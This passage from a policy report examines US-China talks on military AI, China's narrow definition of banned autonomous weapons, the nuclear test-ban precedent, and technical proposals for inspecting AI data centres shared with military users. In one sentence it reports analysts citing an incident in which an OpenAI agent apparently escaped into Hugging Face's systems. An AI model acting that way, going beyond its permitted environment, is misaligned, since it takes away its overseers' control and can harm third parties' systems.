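| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | An exchange of views | None listed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No role stated |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | A separate memorandum between the militaries, still to be concluded |
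| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No role stated |

None of these steps included verification. Lonergan, a specialist in cyber conflict, makes this point about the September agreement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other without limiting what they build. Such measures can prevent an accidental war, but they depend on both sides using them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on a line set up for such incidents.

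### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met. He said he expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of it from the same interview:

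- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

In a hypothetical case, a general orders an attack on an airfield and sends 200 drones, which choose their own targets once they arrive. The third version allows this because a human launched the operation. The second also allows it if each drone strike is too small to count as a major action. The first forbids it unless someone approves every target. Both armed forces are developing drones that work in groups, so they could accept the second or third version far more easily than the first.

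No joint text appears to be public. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but this is much more general than a rule on military operations. By late November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, Hegseth was setting up his Autonomous Warfare Command. Because the promise left "involved" and "major" undefined, the Pentagon had no need to fight it.

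### Does the Treasury avoid the agencies?

Putting the Treasury in charge had advantages. Bessent had the president's trust and a working relationship with He Lifeng, and the two governments had an incident channel on paper within about four months of the Beijing summit. Bessent also chose subjects that could be discussed with little military information. Both governments want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, for example, and they can discuss how to do that without describing their own weapons.

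Asia Society expects the difficulties to come later. The Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI, while the NSA has much more influence in Washington and will insist on a major role in judging the most capable models. As an intelligence agency, the NSA is not an obvious member of the first delegations, but after the June 2026 order it has much of the expertise that Bessent would need. If Chinese officials ask how the United States tests a model's hacking ability before release, the full answer is in a classified benchmark that Bessent's department helped build and cannot share without the other agencies.

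The incident channel could run into the same problem. Suppose an AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company, and Beijing asks whether this was an accident. If a company's test went wrong, the Treasury can say so. Tsinghua University analysts cited one such accident, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as a reason for the two countries to keep talking. But if the agent belonged to an American intelligence service, the Treasury would have to lie or refuse to answer. Once it had confirmed several accidents, each refusal would hint that an intelligence service was involved. The intelligence services would then have a reason to ask the Treasury to answer fewer questions, including harmless ones.

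He Lifeng's officials would have to put the question to China's Ministry of State Security or the PLA, which outrank or bypass them. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

So the Treasury's lead has probably postponed the agencies' objections. The delay can help, because an agency that opposes a vague plan may accept a channel that has already worked for a year. But it can also waste time if diplomats design the talks around subjects the agencies do not care about and then cannot extend them to others. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept that risk. They want the two sides to keep exchanging technical methods, without bargaining over limits, until they trust each other more.

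### The weapons China would ban

China has said more about autonomous weapons in Geneva than in its talks with Washington. In April 2018 its delegation told the CCW meeting that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A working paper that month gave five features of the weapons it had in mind. Such a weapon would

- carry enough force to kill;
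- operate with no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- be impossible to stop once started;
- attack regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what humans expected.

A weapon must have all five features on the list to be banned, so each feature narrows the ban. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but responds to a recall signal, or a landmine, which cannot be recalled but does not learn. It would cover only a machine that kills at random, does not follow its owner's commands and changes in ways the owner cannot predict, and hardly any army would buy one. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" kinds and applied the five features only to the unacceptable kind. The definition that the CCW's experts agreed on in 2026 is far broader, but it only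 determines which weapons to discuss, so China could accept it without widening the ban it favours.

The least flattering explanation is that China wanted credit for supporting a ban while giving up nothing. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that the PLA's air force was advertising a contest for swarms of intelligent drones around the time of the announcement. A promise that covers only use would also let the PLA build and test such weapons until a war began.

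But the definition also fits things Chinese leaders plausibly believe. The party insists on absolute control of its army, and a weapon that nobody can stop would be outside that control. China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts in a 2021 paper on military AI that Lonergan quotes. Its leaders could sincerely fear losing control of such weapons and still want every AI weapon they can control.

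A third possibility is a compromise inside the Chinese government. Diplomats would gain from a ban that pleased developing countries and embarrassed the United States, and the PLA would accept any ban that left its programmes alone. A very narrow definition of the banned weapons would satisfy both. But a single leader who wanted both good publicity and effective drones could have chosen the same definition, and no internal papers have become public that show which explanation is right. The simplest explanation is that China avoided limits on weapons it intended to build, which does not require any disagreement within the government.

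### How China accepted the test ban

Historians know more about an earlier decision, on nuclear testing. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two of China's leading bomb designers, warned the leadership in writing that American and Soviet designs were already so advanced that more tests could improve them little, and that the two countries might soon agree to stop testing to hold back everyone else. They urged China to finish its most important tests quickly, and the leadership agreed.

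China exploded six nuclear devices during the Geneva negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ran from 1994 to 1996. It carried out the last of these, its 45th test overall, on 29 July 1996, announced a halt to testing from the next day, and signed the treaty in September. Its laboratories had not stopped a ban, but their advice had given them ten years to prepare for one. The Chinese designers protected their programme by testing before the ban, whereas the American Joint Chiefs had protected theirs in 1963 by securing a promise of more underground tests.

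From the late 1980s, the Beijing institute that did much of the theoretical work on Chinese warheads also trained a small group of physicists in arms control, and they met American scientists regularly. One of them, Li Bin, joined the Chinese delegation in 1996. Chinese diplomats in those talks had colleagues who understood both the secrets at risk and the methods of verification. The delegation list from Geneva in 2024 includes no comparable institution for military AI.

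Inspection was among China's main concerns. The United States wanted to be able to use its satellites and other intelligence to justify an inspection. China objected that only a few rich countries had such tools and that they could abuse them to spy. The treaty lets a state support a request with intelligence if it collected that intelligence lawfully. China also wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds of the 51-member council, or 34 votes, while the United States wanted a lower threshold. They settled on 30 votes. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

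In *Social States*, a study of China's behaviour in international institutions, Johnston (2008) concludes that China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty mainly out of concern for its standing, because its leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported. The treaty restricted the modernisation of a small and fairly simple arsenal, and no other government paid China to accept it or threatened serious punishment if it refused. His explanation limits how much influence one can credit to the weapons laboratories. They affected the timing and the terms, while the political leaders decided whether to sign. Neither China nor the United States has yet ratified the treaty.

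If the PLA thinks about AI as the bomb designers thought about nuclear testing, it will want to finish its main programmes before a limit takes effect, and may then accept one. This is a guess by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on verification, because no instrument outside China can detect a change in a Chinese drone's software the way a seismograph can detect a nuclear explosion.

### Transparency and the weaker side

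Chinese strategists have a general argument against disclosure, which they developed for nuclear weapons. A country with a small arsenal deters attack partly by keeping its enemy unsure how many missiles it has and where they are. Li Bin made this argument in a 2003 essay, *China and Nuclear Transparency*, as did Wu Riqiang in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013).

Equal transparency takes more from the weaker side. If a state has 100 missiles and its enemy has found 90 and can destroy them, the enemy would still not dare attack, because ten would survive and it cannot even be sure of that number. If inspectors locate the other ten, the state has no deterrent left. A country with thousands of warheads and submarines hidden at sea can publish its totals and lose almost nothing. Chinese officials have long preferred to be open about intentions, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons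 first, which no inspector can check.

This argument is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off as seen by the state with more to lose, and it describes an interest the whole country shares with the PLA. The argument has become less convincing for nuclear weapons as China's stockpile has grown past 600 warheads. Khrushchev used similar reasoning to keep inspectors out.

A list of the data centres that serve the PLA would give an enemy targets to bomb, and an honest account of how far Chinese military software lagged might encourage the United States to press its advantage. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. They also expected tighter controls on China to follow. People who held these views would not volunteer information in the talks.

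Yet China, though the weaker side, has been more open with its civilian models, and anyone can download most of its leading ones. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and they call any such access politically impossible for now. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society warns that Washington easily takes this as a demand for American technology. Each government thus resists disclosure where it has something to protect. China mostly wants to protect the PLA's systems, while the United States wants to protect its companies' best models as well as its own military systems. A deal that required both governments to disclose what they protect would give the PLA and the NSA a common reason to object.

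## Inspecting data centres that also serve military and intelligence work

No treaty yet lets inspectors into AI data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run their models. But researchers have written detailed proposals for such inspections, some of which cover computers that armed forces and intelligence services also use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the fullest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) and require inspectors to approve any run above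 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

Two other reports concentrate on how states could check compliance with whatever limits they agreed on. Harack, Trager and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance* at Oxford in July 2025, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

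### What a monitor would check

The proposals focus on chips because they are the most visible ingredient of a large model. Anyone can copy software or data onto a drive, but a large training run takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and often months of work. The chips are also easy to trace to their source. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that many of the steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies in the world.

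Under the draft treaty, each state would give a joint technical body a register of its chips and update it every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and inspectors would compare it with what they found. These checks would show a site's computing capacity but not what the site was using it for.

Electricity use indicates roughly how hard the chips are working. But a meter alone cannot confirm that the operator ran the declared work, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) points out. The operator also controls the chips' clock speeds, idle states and number formats, which change how much computing the chips can do with a given amount of electricity.

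Traffic between chips is more informative, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. The operator would also declare each job, and the monitor could rerun a sample of jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends coded puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns only whether it is in use.

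None of these checks helps at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the weakest part of the system. If monitors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, a careful cheat would use a hidden site and face a 30 per cent chance of exposure.

### One data centre, two users

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. A technology company uses 12,000 of them for a declared training run for a commercial model. The defence ministry rents the other 8,000 to sort satellite pictures and plan supply routes. A treaty bans undeclared training runs above 10²⁵ operations. If the ministry secretly used its chips for a training run, the run would pass the limit in about 36 days, so the monitor cannot ignore those chips.

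| Measurement | What it shows | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and serial numbers | The most computing the site could do | How much computing the armed forces could call on in a crisis |
| Electricity use over time | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Surges before a military operation; how often the site breaks down |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are training one model together | Which chips do military work; how the company organises its training |
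| Workload records | Whether the jobs add up to a banned run | The ministry's software, data and priorities; the company's methods |
| Search for undeclared sites | Whether the ministry has moved training elsewhere | Secret facilities that have nothing to do with AI |

Daley lists several of these side effects and adds that an analyst could learn more by combining the measurements with satellite images, job advertisements and research publications.

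The monitor can rule out a banned run without seeing everything the ministry does. A run at the limit takes about 7 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and the ministry's chips provide about 17 million in 90 days. If the ministry can prove what it did with a little over 10 million of them, or about 60 per cent, too few remain for a banned run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. If the ministry could spread a run over six months, it would have to account for about 80 per cent of its chip-hours in that period.

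Restricting the network could let the ministry keep all its records secret. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think the slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the data that chips exchange during training. One group working alone would need about six years to reach the limit. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the software. However, the ministry could no longer train its own large models at the site, and better methods of training over slow links could make the restriction useless.

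### Four ways to treat military computing

Exempting military and intelligence work requires no new technology, but in the example the exempt part of the building could complete a banned run in five weeks. The main proposals avoid a general military exemption. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive military and intelligence uses. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body exempt work such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but they do not list military work. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that uses thousands of chips for months, so a ministry with 500 chips would largely escape scrutiny.

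**Separate buildings.** If the ministry moved its military work to a separate building, inspectors could examine the company's chips without going near it. The draft treaty asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, though its commentary says this is not strictly necessary. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. States can start doing this without waiting for a treaty.

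But someone still has to check the ministry's new building, or it becomes exempt from inspection. A purely military building is also an obvious target. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places. Inspectors would need a monitoring device that kept working after the move without revealing where the container had gone.

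The draft treaty would use managed access for sensitive data centres, much as the chemical weapons treaty does for secret sites. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access there, and more of the checks would be automated. According to the commentary, armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and other states may think special treatment unfair.

The automated checks are much less ready than the inspectors they would replace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features inside chips to take roughly another two to five years. Their draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. Until the technology improves, a military data centre would therefore have to admit inspectors, shut down or obtain what amounts to an exemption.

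**Disclosing only compliance.** Harack and colleagues describe a system that would tell a foreign government whether a computation broke the rules and nothing else.

1. As data passes through the military data centre, a device records a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The ministry later sends the full data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprint and run the agreed tests.
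4. The other state receives only the results.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid sending the data anywhere. It lets an operator convince an auditor that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the private data behind it or making the auditor repeat the work (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each step of a training run used the declared data and model, but these require a lot of computation. A version that requires less can prove that a finished model achieves a claimed result on examples the auditor chose. Neither can rule out that the ministry trained another model on other chips.

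A ministry would worry that a foreign-built recorder was a listening device, while the foreign government would worry that a ministry-built one could falsify its records. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two states make the recorders together in factories that use older technology, since the recorders do not need to be as fast as AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, looks for a way to record all of a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust.

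| Approach | Readiness, as the researchers judge it | Agency whose consent matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Requires no new technology | The other state's intelligence services, which must believe they could detect a banned run at an exempt site |
| Separate buildings | States can begin now; movable data centres need research | The defence ministry and intelligence services that now use shared commercial sites |
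| Managed access | Inspectors could start now; the strictest audits are not yet feasible | The agency that runs the site |
| Disclosing only compliance | Not ready today; possible after a few years of serious effort | Signals intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would judge whether the devices were safe |

The last column is inferred from what each approach would expose. An agency such as the NSA would be especially important because few others in government could tell whether a recording device was secure. Its Chinese counterpart might distrust any device the NSA had approved.

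The researchers differ somewhat about how soon the technology will be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some external devices within months, and that states could verify most rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around both external devices and features inside chips until researchers solve several open problems. None of them offers an easy way to check AI in weapons, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification there even after five years of work.

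*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include cryptographic proofs of training. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not disputes over sovereignty, which would probably be the basis of a defence ministry's objections.

### Intelligence agencies as inspectors

If the ministry moved its 8,000 chips to an undeclared building, inspectors would not know where to go. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The ministry's building would be slightly too small to find reliably, but it could still finish a banned run in 36 days.

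Public records leave large gaps too. Epoch AI, a research group, identified facilities holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it searched only for large ones. It traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Some of these chips may be in ordinary commercial sites, but there are enough to fill many hidden sites.

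Spies, intercepted messages and informants would have to fill the gaps left by inspections. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six separate ways to check compliance, along with chip features, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Governments already have intelligence services and can use them without anyone's permission. But the evidence is hard for other countries to check, and sharing it may expose a source.

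The draft treaty gives intelligence agencies a central role, with the United States and China each running its own verification effort that builds on its intelligence services. The joint technical body would have to give both governments everything it received, unfiltered. The NSA and CIA would therefore regularly learn the locations, types and connections of China's declared AI chips, including any that served the PLA. They would also receive 14 days' notice before China moved chips. China's agencies would learn the same about American chips.

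American agencies backed New START partly because it would teach them about Russian forces, and agencies that now guess at China's computing capacity might support a register of AI chips for a similar reason. But New START opened only strategic weapons sites to inspection, whereas an AI register would also cover computers that analyse intelligence or plan operations. Within a single agency, some officials might want to read the Chinese register while others want to keep their own chips off the American one.

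Under the draft, either government could also block a surprise inspection, including one at its own sites. The treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. No single state has such a veto under the chemical weapons treaty. If the council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The host could delete software in that time, but it would struggle to move thousands of chips unnoticed, since officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles.

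### Does better technology help?

Harack and colleagues argue that better verification gives governments more room to agree, and cite new methods for checking missiles, which led to the 1987 treaty. Daley argues that better verification can also reduce that room through a feedback loop.

The shared data centre shows how this might happen. The ministry fears spying, so it withholds its workload records and offers only power readings, from which the foreign monitor cannot tell whether the chips are training a model. Opponents of the treaty in the monitor's country, including agencies whose consent the government needs, use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it requires more access, which increases the ministry's fear of spying. As Gallagher found in the test ban talks, science alone cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable.

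A foreign monitor might use AI to detect training from a data centre's power readings, but the same software might also detect preparations for a military operation. Even repeated reports that a laboratory has complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. A ministry may also refuse to release data that seems harmless today because future software might find more in it.

Both arguments fit Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Suppose the monitor needs access at level 5 and the ministry will accept at most level 4. A device that gives the same assurance at level 3 makes a deal possible. But if better software lets the monitor learn more from each level of access and it still needs level 5, the ministry may lower its limit to level 2, which widens the gap between them.

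The X-ray sensor used in inspections at Votkinsk was narrowly designed, whereas laboratory tests during inspections at a rocket propellant plant revealed classified ingredients. Technology thus seems most likely to help when it limits in advance what information can leave the site. A fixed test that reports only a pass or a fail is safer for the host than a detailed recording that analysts can study for years.

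The political part of the loop is not automatic, because an agency may accept doubt if it gets something in return, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963, or if it expects to learn a lot about its rival. Daley also does not assume that a deal is always possible. If one state thought a short lead in AI would give it a permanent advantage, it would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not across a whole treaty when a state is hostile. Filterability also conflicts with the draft treaty's rule that the technical body must pass everything to both governments. That rule would reassure each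 government that nobody was hiding evidence, but it would make a defence ministry much less willing to supply any.

### Who will build and test the tools?

Baker and colleagues listed research funding, pilot programmes and attempts to break the devices among the field's open challenges. They suggested that AI security institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might provide money, and that intelligence agencies might help try to break the devices. Their involvement would give the security agencies early influence over the design of a system they might later oppose, but it could also produce a system they were willing to use, as Sandia's early work on missile factories did.

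In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option of slowing AI down if it began to improve faster than people could understand or control it. The letter mentions existing work to monitor new models, but testing a model before release does not show whether a data centre is secretly training another.

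OpenAI hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) described American AI policy at the time as chaotic and fast-changing.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down, and other large developers supported the idea. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers' reactions as mixed. Vice-President Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. China dismissed the American calls as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

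None of these reactions amounts to a programme to build the tools, and the recent agreements between Presidents Trump and Xi do not provide for one. Trump's Super Intelligence Force might still take up the request.

Governments could try the methods at home first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to the letter by proposing American regulation that other countries might later join. If such rules led to domestic inspections, American officials could practise at a shared data centre before any foreign inspector arrived. They could give one team the power readings and network records and ask what it could learn about the military work, as in the trial inspection at the Monsanto plant. The ministry and the inspectors would then have evidence of how much each measurement revealed.
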